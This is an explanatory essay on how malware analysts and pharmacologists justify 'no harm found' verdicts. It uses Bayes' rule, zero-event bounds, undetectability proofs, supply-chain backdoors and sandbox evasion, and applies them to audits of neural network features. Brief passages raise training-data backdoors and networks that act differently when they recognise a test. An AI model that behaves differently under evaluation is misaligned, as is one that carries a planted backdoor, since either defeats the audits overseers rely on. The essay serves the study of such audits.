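# Absence-of-harm claims in malware analysis and drug off-target screening, and what they offer audits of unnamed neural network features

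## What does a search that finds no harm tell you?

An absence-of-harm claim is a statement that something is safe enough to use because tests found no harm. Malware analysts make such claims when they let an unknown program run on a customer's machine, and pharmacologists make them when they let a new compound go forward to patients. Neither group fully understands what it clears. People who audit neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI, face a similar task, because a network has internal parts that nobody can put into words. Malware analysts and pharmacologists have had decades to learn how their claims fail, and auditors may be able to use that experience. But the comparison fails wherever programs, compounds and networks differ in ways that matter.

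### A program, a molecule and a feature

Most software reaches its users as a binary, a compiled program that a machine can read, and the analyst usually lacks the source code. Obfuscation, which means rewriting or packing a program so that its code is hard to read, makes the analyst's work harder. Ciubotariu (2013), in *The clean theory*, described this work from inside the security company Symantec. He treated a file as a long chain of small blocks of code that is clean only if every block is clean. An analyst who finds one bad block can stop there and call the file malicious. To reach a clean verdict, the decision to treat the file as harmless, the analyst has to check every block. Notepad, the Windows text editor, has roughly 1,500 blocks. Stuxnet, a sabotage worm, had about 12,000, and three senior engineers needed more than four months to go through them.

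Chemists design a new drug molecule to act on one protein, its target, but it may also bind to some of the thousands of other proteins in the body. Pharmacologists call the result an off-target effect. Some of these effects are dangerous. For example, drugs that block a heart channel called hERG can disturb the heart's rhythm. Others do nothing noticeable, or even help. In *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* (2023), Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues tested 1,958 marketed drugs in 200 laboratory assays, with a median of 66 per drug. They found 684 off-target activities that were missing from the databases they consulted and that might matter at the concentrations patients reach.

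The third object is a feature of a neural network. As a network processes its input, it produces long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. A feature is a direction in that activity, in effect a particular weighting of the numbers, which researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. They extract features with tools such as sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary) and then try to describe each one in words, for example as "responds to French text". An unnamed feature is one that nobody has adequately described. It may have no important effect, or it may matter a great deal in some rare situation.

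### Bayes' rule for a negative test

Medical statisticians warn against reading "no harm found" as "harmless" with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Altman and Bland (1995), in a paper with that title, thought misreading non-significant findings was a far greater problem than overselling significant ones. Alderson (2004), in an editorial with the same title, added that studies labelled "negative" may have been too small to rule out important differences.

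Taken literally the slogan is too strong. If a search would almost certainly have found the harm, its silence counts for a lot. How much it counts depends on two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the harm is present, and specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the harm is absent. A third quantity, the prior, is the probability of harm before anyone runs the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, set out Bayes' rule for a positive result. For a negative result, each rate gives way to its complement:

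P(harm | no alarm) = P(harm) × (1 − sensitivity) / [P(harm) × (1 − sensitivity) + P(no harm) × specificity]

Suppose 1% of objects are harmful and the test has a specificity of 95%. Of 10,000 objects, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. The test passes 9,405 of the harmless ones, and the number of harmful ones it passes depends on its sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Harmful objects that pass | Harmless objects that pass | Chance that an object which passed is harmful |
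|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 9,405 | 0.53% |
| 99% | 1 | 9,405 | 0.011% |
| 5% | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |

If the test's sensitivity is 5%, a pass doesn't change the probability of harm, because the test flags one in twenty harmful objects and one in twenty harmless ones. If the sensitivity is below 5%, a pass raises that probability. At a sensitivity of 1%, for example, the probability of harm after a pass is about 1.04%, slightly higher than before the test. This could happen with malware whose author has made it look more ordinary than ordinary software.

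The same clean result can justify release in one setting and be nearly worthless in another, because its value depends on the prior as much as on the test. Ciubotariu reported in 2013 that roughly three in four files sent to Symantec for analysis received a detection signature. If 75% of files are malicious before testing, a file that passes a test with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity still has about a 3% chance of being malicious. With 50% sensitivity and the same specificity, the chance is about 61%.

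Raising the alarm at everything isn't a workable way to increase sensitivity either. In the example above, 495 harmless objects set off the alarm, along with at most 99 harmful ones. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), even a relatively small rate of false alarms can lead users to ignore warnings.

Repeating a test helps only if its misses are independent. If each test has 50% sensitivity, a second independent test would cut the remaining probability of harm from 0.53% to about 0.28%. If the second run would miss the same harmful objects as the first, it adds nothing.

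An analyst can sometimes estimate the sensitivity of his search through a program from how much of the code he has read. If someone hides one malicious block among Notepad's 1,500 and the analyst reads half of them at random, he finds it half the time. If there are five such blocks in random places, he finds at least one about 97% of the time. Both figures depend on the generous assumptions that he recognises a malicious block on sight and that its author did not put it where he was least likely to look.

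Philosophers dispute whether this kind of calculation covers every legitimate use of absent evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses "Probabilistic View" for the position that absence of evidence counts when finding evidence was highly expected. He objects that geologists and others who study the deep past argue from absence even though they typically do not expect to find much. On his own "Pragmatic View", such arguments are warranted because they offer a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That may well be right for research, where a provisional finding of absence can guide the next dig. It gives less support to someone deciding whether to release a drug or run a program, because that decision comes before the further inquiry.

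### Zero events in n trials

The only evidence is often a count of zero. For this case, Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, gave a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the derivation to surgeons. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for n above 30. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that cost a limb or a life. The data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

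Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new agent's rate is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. By this rule, lowering the bound to the old agent's rate would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

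Winkler and colleagues think the bound ignores too much prior knowledge. Before the trial, a doctor might reasonably expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without an event, that doctor should put the risk for the next patient at 0.022%, with an upper 95% value of 0.11%. In their analysis, starting from supposed ignorance works badly because commonly used "noninformative" priors give upper values from almost zero to 1.8% on the same data. The criticism is sound, but it creates a problem for anyone studying an object with no close relatives. The doctor's expectation is based on an older agent with a long record, and an auditor looking at a feature that nobody can describe has to say what to use instead.

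They also warn that a bound that looks cautious may understate the risk. When a newborn was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after some 13,000 correct negatives, the rule-of-three bound on false positives implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own estimate, using what they knew of the test, was 5.3%. After a negative result, a low estimate of sensitivity or specificity is always cautious, because it raises the calculated probability of harm.

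The bound covers only events that someone would have noticed. If half of the reactions to the contrast agent went unrecorded, the bound would double to 3.6%. The same rule limits what a tester can claim about a test's sensitivity. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches at least 99% of harmful cases, as in the 99% row of the table above, the tester needs about 300 known harmful cases and must catch every one. With ten known cases, all caught, the exact formula supports a sensitivity of only about 74% or more.

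### Adversarial and non-adversarial harm

Three hundred known cases support a prediction about the next case only if it comes from the same source, and whether it does depends on what produces the harm.

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham drew the contrast for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish who is who. Ordinary engineers program "Murphy's" computer, where things go wrong by accident. Protocol designers in effect program Satan's, because a hostile opponent can alter messages at will. These protocols run to perhaps two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding flaws years after publication. Abadi noticed in 1994 that anyone who received a message under one protocol from 1982 could pass himself off as the sender to third parties for as long as the message's timestamp remained valid. Twelve years of use without trouble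 would have put a tight bound on the rate of random failure, but it bounded the risk of attack very little, because only one person needed to think of the attack.

*Schneider on Security* attributes the difference to incentives. Natural events, such as thunderstorms or stray particles striking a chip, cause components to fail at rates no one controls. Unlike these events, an attacker has a motive and can study the defence before acting.

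Attackers change their malware by adding functions and new obfuscation, so a detector trained on past patterns may fail to recognise the new versions, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) explains. The experiments in *TESSERACT* (2024) showed that careless test designs, such as those that ignore the order in which samples appeared, hide how classifiers perform over time. Even regular retraining did not guarantee steady performance. Samples are also hard to date, because their creation times are generally unknown. A 99% detection rate on last year's collection therefore applies only to that collection, and attackers may have tested this year's malware against the same detector.

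Drug molecules are not designed to evade tests. Screening is still less sensitive when testers lack an assay for the relevant protein or have not seen the molecule's chemical class before. Adding an assay closes the gap, and new molecules will not be designed to get around it. Sensitivity measured on known cases therefore applies to new ones when the harm is non-adversarial and the new cases resemble the old. When the harm is adversarial, the measured sensitivity is closer to an upper limit, which starts to fall once the other side learns of the test.

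Features fall somewhere between the two. They are closer to chemistry in that training produces them and no one writes them by hand. But a person could tamper with the training data to plant a harmful behaviour, and a sufficiently capable network might act differently when it recognises a test. In either case, an auditor would have reason to treat the feature as a malware analyst treats a suspicious file.

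### What to ask of each practice

Whether a practice can support an absence-of-harm claim turns largely on three questions.

Unlike a molecule, a program can behave differently when tested, so a search can miss the harm it does elsewhere. Molecules are still hard to test, because a dish is a poor copy of a body. A program need not be malicious to behave differently. Ciubotariu's example is the Windows command prompt, which contains code that deletes many files without asking, but only when the user supplies the right parameters. A tester who never supplies them won't see any files deleted. Malware can also check whether it is running in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment for unknown programs. The corresponding worry for a feature is that it becomes active only on inputs the auditor did not think to try.

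Pharmacologists have a partial list of harms to test for, which they turn into panels, fixed sets of assays for proteins linked to side effects. Sutherland and colleagues note that the number of proteins with a well-established role in side effects is limited. Only about a third of the 719 published links they tested reached clear statistical significance, though some of the others may be real links with too little data to confirm them. Malware analysts can recognize many harmful acts, but their list is never complete because malware writers keep adding new ones. An auditor of an unnamed feature lacks the description that would usually suggest which harms to test for, but can still look for harm in what the network does when the feature is active.

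In pharmacology, knowing the dose can overturn a first impression of a drug's safety. The safety margin is the concentration at which a drug acts on an off-target, divided by the free concentration reached in patients. The cancer drug sunitinib was active below 10 micromolar in 51% of its assay groups, but its free concentration in blood plasma peaks at only 6.3 nanomolar, and the only activity likely to matter in patients was the intended one. The antibiotic cefepime showed no activity below 10 micromolar, but it reaches 260 micromolar in patients, so six off-target activities above the cut-off may be relevant. A program has no comparable dose, since a single run of a single block of code can wipe a disk. A neural network feature does have a level of activity, which researchers can raise artificially (steering) or set to zero (ablation). A dose is therefore measurable in principle, but a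 safety margin would be meaningful only if harm rose with activity in a regular way, and an auditor would have to show this for the feature in question.

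## How do analysts decide that an unknown program is clean?

In principle, an analyst has to read all of a program before calling it clean. Ciubotariu writes this rule as a logical chain, S = P1 & P2 & … & Pn, in which each P is true if one block of the file is clean. The engineers who worked on Stuxnet each got through at most about 1,000 blocks a month, and at that pace one of them would need six weeks to read Notepad. Notepad is surely easier to read than a sabotage worm, but even a tenfold speed-up would not be enough to handle the number of files that arrive. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day, which does not include the clean files.

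The rule also compounds small errors. Suppose an analyst wrongly flags one clean block in a thousand as malicious. Over 1,500 clean blocks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78%, so the analyst would reject most clean programs of Notepad's size unless he rechecked every suspicion. Analysts shorten the work with tools that recognise library code shared by many programs, or that find the original clean version of a file and compare the new one against it. Both kinds of tool rely on an earlier verdict, but Ciubotariu says a large number of blocks still need a human reader.

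### Clean code with a harmful use

Some blocks of code can be judged only in context. For example, the Windows command prompt, cmd.exe, contains code that deletes files. Ciubotariu treats each parameter that controls this code as a statement of the form "if P then Q". The code does nothing unless the user supplies the parameter, and then it does what the user ordered, so the file counts as clean either way. If he found the same block by itself in a separate program, he would class that program as malicious.

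NetCat is harder to classify. Network administrators commonly use this command-line tool to open connections between machines, and intruders use it to open backdoors, or hidden ways into a system. Ciubotariu considers it clean, but because it turns up so often in attacks, Symantec reported it as a "security assessment tool" and let the user ignore the warning.

These cases are a problem for the logical chain, in which each block is true or false regardless of what surrounds it. Ciubotariu handles them by also requiring that a clean file come from a known, reputable source and serve a well-defined, good purpose. Reading the code can't establish either. *Intractable Problems in Malware Analysis and Practical Solutions*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, cites Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal treatment of computer viruses, for the more general point that whether a sequence of code is a virus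 depends on the environment in which it runs. A clean verdict therefore applies to a file in a particular setting, so an analyst who clears NetCat for an administrator's laptop has not cleared it for a cash machine.

### Why no program can check every program

If people take too long to read an unknown program, another program might check it instead. Cohen (1984) showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can do this perfectly. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

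Cohen argued that no detector can accept any program, always finish, and return "true" exactly when the program is a virus. If such a detector, D, existed, an attacker could write what Cohen called a contradictory virus, a program that runs D on its own code and acts on the result. If D returns "true", the program exits without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D returns "false", the program infects another file, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases. Selçuk and colleagues mention a small gap in this argument, found by Steinparz. If D itself infects files while it runs, any program that runs D is a virus, and "true" is correct. Cohen later closed the gap with a proof that starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Turing had shown no general procedure can answer.

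Watching what programs do, instead of reading them, runs into the same difficulty. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a binary. A compiler fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only when given particular inputs. To predict when that will happen, a detector has to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which Cohen had already shown to be impossible.

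As 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) points out, Cohen's definition covers how a virus spreads but not the damage it does. Most malware that worries analysts today need not spread at all. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, covers this malware too. It shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

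No checker can always tell whether a program deletes a user's files. Suppose one could. For any program A and input i, we can build a program T that simulates A on i, discarding A's own effects, and then deletes the files. T deletes the files exactly when A stops on i, so the checker's result on T would show whether A stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same proof works for stealing passwords or opening a backdoor.

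Cohen had shown that for every detector there is some virus it gets wrong. In 2000, *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, by Chess and White, described one virus that every detector gets wrong, even if the detector's developers have a sample of the virus and understand it completely. Each copy of the virus carries a subroutine that it runs on its own code. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy exits. Otherwise, the copy replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. The replacement can be any program, so for each proposed detector C, some possible copy carries C as its subroutine. If C returns "true" on that copy, the copy exits, so C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", the copy spreads, so C has missed a virus.

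Chess and White thought their proof would have little immediate practical impact. No customer would complain if an antivirus product flagged a non-spreading program with this odd structure. The proof rules out a detector that catches this virus without false alarms, and commercial products have never met that standard.

### What the proofs leave open

Each of these proofs is about a single procedure that must be correct for every program, and analysts can relax that requirement in several ways.

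One way to make the impossible problems solvable is to limit the programs. Real computers have finite memory, and real attacks take finite time. Selçuk and colleagues report that several problems that are impossible in general become solvable when the program's length or running time is bounded. Most of the bounded versions are NP-complete, so no known method solves the worst cases efficiently, although typical cases may be much easier. A buyer can also insist on programs written in a restricted form. Compilers for statically typed languages, for instance, can reject code that would misuse one kind of data as another because programmers must write in a way that lets the compiler check for it.

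Another approach is to prove a property of one particular program. Rice's theorem still allows an engineer to prove, for example, that a specific file viewer never opens a network connection. The proof takes work for each program, and the engineer must first define which behaviour would count as harm. That would be awkward for cmd.exe, since it is designed to delete files on command.

A tool may also give no verdict. Selçuk and colleagues describe a system by Christodorescu and co-workers that compares a program with templates of malicious behaviour, such as a loop that decrypts hidden code or a routine for mass mailing, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". It detected all seven variants of the email worm Netsky and all seven of Bagle, but missed all seven of a third worm, Sober, because the prototype could not match calls into Microsoft's Visual Basic library. In a set of harmless programs,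 it could not disassemble 2.22%, and Selçuk and colleagues report the other 97.78% as "detected as benign". But the system cannot detect that a program is benign, because it can only return "yes" or "don't know". It returned "don't know" for both these harmless programs and the Sober worms, and only the testers' prior knowledge distinguished them.

The remaining option is to accept some errors and choose which kind. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends seeking solutions that work well in practice. Antivirus vendors choose to miss some malware because false alarms harm them more. *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022), by an analyst at the German antivirus firm G DATA, explains why. The Windows folder on a typical machine holds about 500,000 files. A detector that wrongly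 flags 5% of clean files would flag 25,000 of them, and removing those files would break most machines. The analyst puts the tolerable false-alarm rate for an antivirus product below 0.001%.

His earlier detector missed far more malware when he lowered its false alarm rate. When it flagged 8.81% of clean files, it caught 98.47% of malware. When it flagged 0.17%, still far above the tolerable rate, it caught only 37.80%. If 1% of files are malicious, as in the earlier example, a file that passes the first setting has about a 0.02% chance of being malicious. A file that passes the second has about a 0.6% chance, not much below the initial 1%.

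Vendors handle this by stacking many detectors, so that one may catch what another misses. G DATA says any single layer can have an arbitrarily high miss rate, provided it catches something new without too much loss of speed. Vendors therefore never meant a program to count as clean just because one layer didn't flag it. If no layer flags it, the evidence that it is clean is stronger, to the extent that the layers miss different malware.

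### Trusting a file without reading it

For most files, analysts take a cheaper route and ask where the file came from and whether anyone has seen it before.

The narrowest method is to check the program against an allowlist of file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single byte gives a different hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the hashes of known software in its National Software Reference Library, which investigators use to skip familiar files. A match shows that a file is an exact copy of one in the catalogue, but not that anyone has read the code. The library even includes some hacking tools, because its purpose is to identify software.

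A digital signature covers more files than a list of known hashes, but it requires more trust. (This is unrelated to a detection signature, the pattern an antivirus product uses to recognise malware.) The publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check that the file has not changed since. An analyst who trusts the publisher can clear its next release on the day it appears, which a hash list can't do. But he is also trusting code that did not exist when he decided to trust the publisher.

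Ciubotariu argues that files from large, well-known companies may count as clean "within certain limits of certitude" without a full analysis, because legitimate companies have a reputation to maintain and malware authors do not. His exceptions are Sony BMG's copy protection, which in 2005 installed a rootkit (software that hides itself deep in the operating system), and malware that attackers signed with legitimate certificates. He also reported that 83% of threat files used a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program until it runs. If a file supposedly came from a trustworthy source but showed signs of obfuscation, a custom packer or a mismatched signature, he put the chance that it was a threat above 95%.

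He also names popularity as a factor in trust, presumably because a file that has run on a million machines has had a million chances to cause a complaint. The absence of complaints is zero-events evidence, and it covers only harm that somebody would have noticed and traced to the file.

G DATA treats allowlisting as a last resort. Malware can use the same certificate, keyword or behaviour that exempts a program. Programs also change daily, so a list tied to particular versions needs constant updating. Some programs, such as remote-access tools, are clean when an administrator uses them but harmful when an attacker installs them silently, so no allowlist entry can be right for both cases.

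### The words on the verdict

Since a file can pass on its origin or on an analysis, or fail to get any real analysis, the wording of the verdict matters. The makers of security products differ in how much of this they let the customer see. OPSWAT's *Report Verdict*, which documents the firm's automated malware sandbox, keeps the grounds apart:

| Verdict | Ground | Recommended action | Threat level |
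|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The hash is in the National Software Reference Library or on a custom allowlist, or the file has a valid certificate from a reputable vendor | None | −1 |
| Undetermined | The file type is unsupported, the data are insufficient or the analysis is inconclusive | Malware analysis | 0 |
| No Threat Detected | Reputation data and threat indicators show no known capability typical of malware | None | 0.1 to 0.25 |

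Three further grades run from "Low Risk" up to "Confirmed Threat", which has a level of 1. "No Threat Detected" means only that the search found no threat, which doesn't guarantee that the file is harmless. A file can be graded "Trusted" on other grounds, without any analysis of its behaviour.

OPSWAT's numeric threat levels are more misleading than its verbal verdicts. The company advises customers who connect their own software to use the threat level, because the wording of the verdicts may change in later versions. But an undetermined file gets a lower threat level than one the product analysed without detecting a threat. A customer who blocks everything above 0.3 will let undetermined files through, although OPSWAT recommends malware analysis for them.

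OPSWAT also warns that its product may rate a legitimate program with powerful functions "High Risk" on a network without internet access, where it can't look up certificates or reputations. The code is the same on a connected network, so the milder verdict there comes from the program's reputation.

Palo Alto Networks' *Verdicts*, for an older version of its endpoint product, uses blunter terms. "Unknown" means the analysis service has received the sample but not yet analysed it. "Benign" means the sample "is safe and does not exhibit malicious behavior". Here "safe" is a conclusion drawn from a test that found no malicious behaviour, and a reader cannot tell how strong that test was. "Grayware" covers programs that are obtrusive but not a direct threat, which is roughly how Symantec classified NetCat. The product reports separately whether a trusted signer signed the file.

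### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Trusting a program because of who published it fails badly when an attacker has broken into the publisher's systems. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence got into the company's build system and added a backdoor to Orion. From March 2020 SolarWinds sent customers the altered updates with its own valid digital signature, and it later estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one. Checking the signature would not have revealed the backdoor, and neither would reading SolarWinds' stored source code, because the intruders swapped in their version only while the build was running.

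The security company FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login, and the employee said the phone was not his. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion and announced the backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after the first altered updates went out. US officials later counted about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders had gone on to exploit. The case shows that popularity can be misleading evidence that a program is clean. By the rule of three, 18,000 installations without a complaint would put the upper bound on harm at about three affected customers. That bound was too low because victims who had not noticed the intrusion did not complain.

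XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor under the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, gained the trust of its overworked maintainer and became able to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a particular secret key run commands through the remote-login service on some Linux systems. Jia Tan had hidden the payload in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable release but not in the public code repository, where other developers would have been most likely to read it.

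Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring performance on a test machine when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the compression library and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the bad versions had reached the testing and development editions of several Linux distributions, but not the main stable ones.

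In both cases the file had every sign of coming from a trusted source, and people found the backdoor only because of a side effect that the attackers had failed to hide. Once FireEye and Freund noticed these side effects, they knew which code to read. Without one, an analyst would have to read every block of a trusted file.

### Automated reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, and AI systems can now do part of it. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (Microsoft, August 2025) describes a prototype. A language model first uses standard tools to map the possible routes through a program, then examines it function by function and records the evidence for each claim. A separate tool checks these claims against statements from Microsoft's experts, and the system then classifies the program as malicious or benign.

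Microsoft reported the precision and recall of Project Ire in two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is another name for sensitivity. On public Windows drivers, the small programs that connect hardware to the operating system, Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless drivers. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.26, and it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files.

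Microsoft stresses the system's high precision, which matters to someone who wants to block files. The reliability of a clean verdict depends on how many of the files the system passes are malicious. Microsoft does not give the share of malicious files in either set, but its three figures together imply about 54% for the drivers and about 55% for the hard files. By Bayes' rule, a driver that the system had passed still had about a 17% chance of being malicious. For the hard files the chance fell only from 55% to roughly 49%, so a "benign" verdict from Project Ire gave the experts almost no evidence that a file was clean. The system has no "undetermined" verdict, which would have described most of these cases better.

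Human experts would not necessarily do much better on the same files. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Microsoft's Mike Walker said that in several cases the system had contradicted a human expert and was right. Microsoft says progress is hard to measure because malware classification lacks a "computable validator", an automatic check that settles whether a verdict is correct. Some behaviours, such as protection against reverse engineering, occur in both legitimate and malicious programs, so an expert still makes the final judgement.

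Planted backdoors avoid this problem because the testers know where they are. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, put backdoors into open-source network programs, compiled them and gave AI agents the binaries along with free reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks an agent had to give the address of the function that held the backdoor. The backdoors were simple enough that a skilled human could have found them fairly easily. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean binaries, models reported backdoors or other problems that weren't there 28% of the time. In later results, reported in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms on the clean programs. A clean report from that model would still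 only cut the odds of a backdoor roughly in half.

One success and one failure in the experiment are more informative than the averages. The success was in a web server, where Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes. A search for suspicious text turned up nothing, so the agent listed the functions that each library imports and found one that runs shell commands. It traced the call to a function whose name referred to a debug header, and called this a classic backdoor pattern. The name was still readable in the binary, and a more careful attacker would have chosen a less revealing one.

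The failure was in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function and saw the call that ran a shell command. It concluded that this was dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts, without checking the command's source, which was a network packet that anyone could send. As with cmd.exe, running a command is legitimate in dnsmasq, and the harm lay in who could supply it. The agent read the harmful code and still passed it, so the share of code read, used earlier as a rough guide to an analyst's sensitivity, would have overstated the agent's sensitivity.

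The models in that experiment are no longer the strongest. Spence and colleagues tested newer ones on 19 programs that they wrote from scratch and kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code, and many versions are protected against analysis. The benchmark measures whether an agent understands a program well enough to complete set tasks, such as decoding a file format or undoing the effects of mock malware. It does not test whether an agent can find a hidden backdoor in otherwise legitimate code. In the standard setting, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the cases and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Malware cases were among the hardest. In Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), a public scoreboard for the same benchmark, the best model fully solved only 8% of the malware cases, compared with 66% of the network protocol cases.

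Obfuscation still helps the attacker, though less against the strongest model. Added obfuscation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. Removing function names from a binary also hurt the agents, but compiler optimisation, which traditionally hinders human analysts, hardly affected them. Spence and colleagues infer that the agents rely more on names than on instructions, which would fit the web-server case. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the study, largely kept its score on obfuscated programs. With its safeguards switched off and no limit on spending, it solved 99.2% of cases in at least one of four attempts.

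Spence and colleagues add that picking out the correct attempt remains a significant challenge. That matters more for clean verdicts than for detections. When the agent reports a backdoor in one of four attempts, it also gives an address where an analyst can read the code. If it reports nothing in all four, the analyst has no address to check and has to know how often the agent misses the kind of backdoor he is worried about. To measure that, he needs test programs with backdoors like the ones a real attacker would hide.

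## What does a quiet run in a malware sandbox show?

When reading a program's code takes too long, an analyst can run the program and watch what happens. The analyst doesn't need to understand any code to notice that the test documents have become unreadable. But a run shows only what the program did that time, and a program that did no harm in one run may do harm in another.

### From isolation to verdict

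For *SoK*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed more than 350 papers from two decades and analysed 84 that used sandboxes on Windows malware. Most of the sandbox setups follow the same steps.

The operator starts with a machine that the program can damage without consequences. It may be an emulator (which imitates a computer entirely in software), a virtual machine (which uses part of a real computer's hardware), or a separate physical computer. The operator isolates it from real systems and redirects or limits its network traffic so that the malware cannot attack anyone else.

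Next, the analyst installs the monitoring. A monitor inside the test machine records the most detail, but the program under test may detect or bypass it. A monitor outside the machine is harder to detect but may miss context, such as which process sent a message.

The analyst chooses the version of Windows, the installed software, the user's files and any simulated mouse clicks, then sets a time limit and starts the program. The monitor records a trace, which is a list of actions such as creating files, changing settings in the Windows registry, starting other processes and contacting servers.

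Finally, analysts judge the trace using either rules that match known bad actions, such as a command line that a particular group of intruders uses, or a classifier trained on traces of known malware and known harmless programs. A run can therefore end without an alarm because the program did nothing harmful, because the monitor missed the harm, or because the rules or the classifier failed to recognise it.

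### Why malware may do nothing

Some malware needs something the sandbox lacks. Alrawi and colleagues ran 200 samples of a family called Blacknet in a carefully prepared sandbox, and 72% of them crashed because system components were missing or the samples did not work with Windows 10. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, by Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, describes a worm called Ramnit that attacks a weakness in Windows to gain more privileges, but only on a vulnerable version of Windows 7 and only if the user who started it is not an administrator.

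Other malware waits before acting. A sandbox can skip simple pauses by faking the passage of time, but that doesn't help if the program depends on an event that won't happen until next month. One team that Alrawi and colleagues cite ran samples for two minutes a day for between 33 and 88 days, saving the machine's state after each run and resuming from it the next day.

A program may also stay quiet because it is waiting for a trigger that never comes. Much malware takes orders from a server, which may have gone offline, or the criminals running it may have no interest in the machine. To attract such criminals, another team built eight test machines that seemed to belong to different people, including a doctor, a politician, a gamer and a bitcoin miner.

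Lastly, the program may detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful, a worry that people who test AI models share. In the prepared sandbox, 70.5% of samples from the Formbook family failed to run for this reason. Symantec reported in 2014 that 18% of malware samples did not run in a virtual machine, while a later study put the share of malware with some form of sandbox evasion at 40% to 80%. The two figures measure different things, since a program's sandbox check can fail to detect the sandbox it is in.

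An operator who has only the trace often can't tell these cases apart, or distinguish them from a harmless program that does little. In one collection of 1.6 million malware samples, as many as 62% showed no activity in the sandbox. Alrawi and colleagues think the test environment may be part of the reason.

### How long to watch

The time limit is the easiest setting to change, and for years researchers mostly guessed it. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found limits from 30 seconds to an hour in published work, and hardly any paper gave a reason. To learn what companies do, the researchers wrote a small program that contacted their server every ten seconds, and submitted it to public scanning services. Over the next month it ran in 32 sandboxes, 23 of which ran it exactly once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes.

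They then ran 100,000 fresh files, about 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. An emulator recorded every run, and they replayed the recordings to see which blocks of code had executed and when. Of all the blocks that ran, 98% had run within the first two minutes. A classifier also did best with data from those two minutes. Over half of the malicious programs that ran properly ended within the first minute. Simple pauses made a notable difference to only about 3% of samples.

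These results give good support to a two-minute limit when the aim is to learn as much as possible about many files in a day. They give less support to a verdict that a file is clean, for three reasons.

The 98% is a share of what was observed in 15 minutes. If a program stays dormant for a day, its harmful code doesn't run in that time, so the figure excludes it. Network behaviour also takes longer to appear than code. In an earlier study with runs of up to an hour, the first five minutes revealed 95% of the network protocols that the malware used but only 23.6% of the addresses it contacted.

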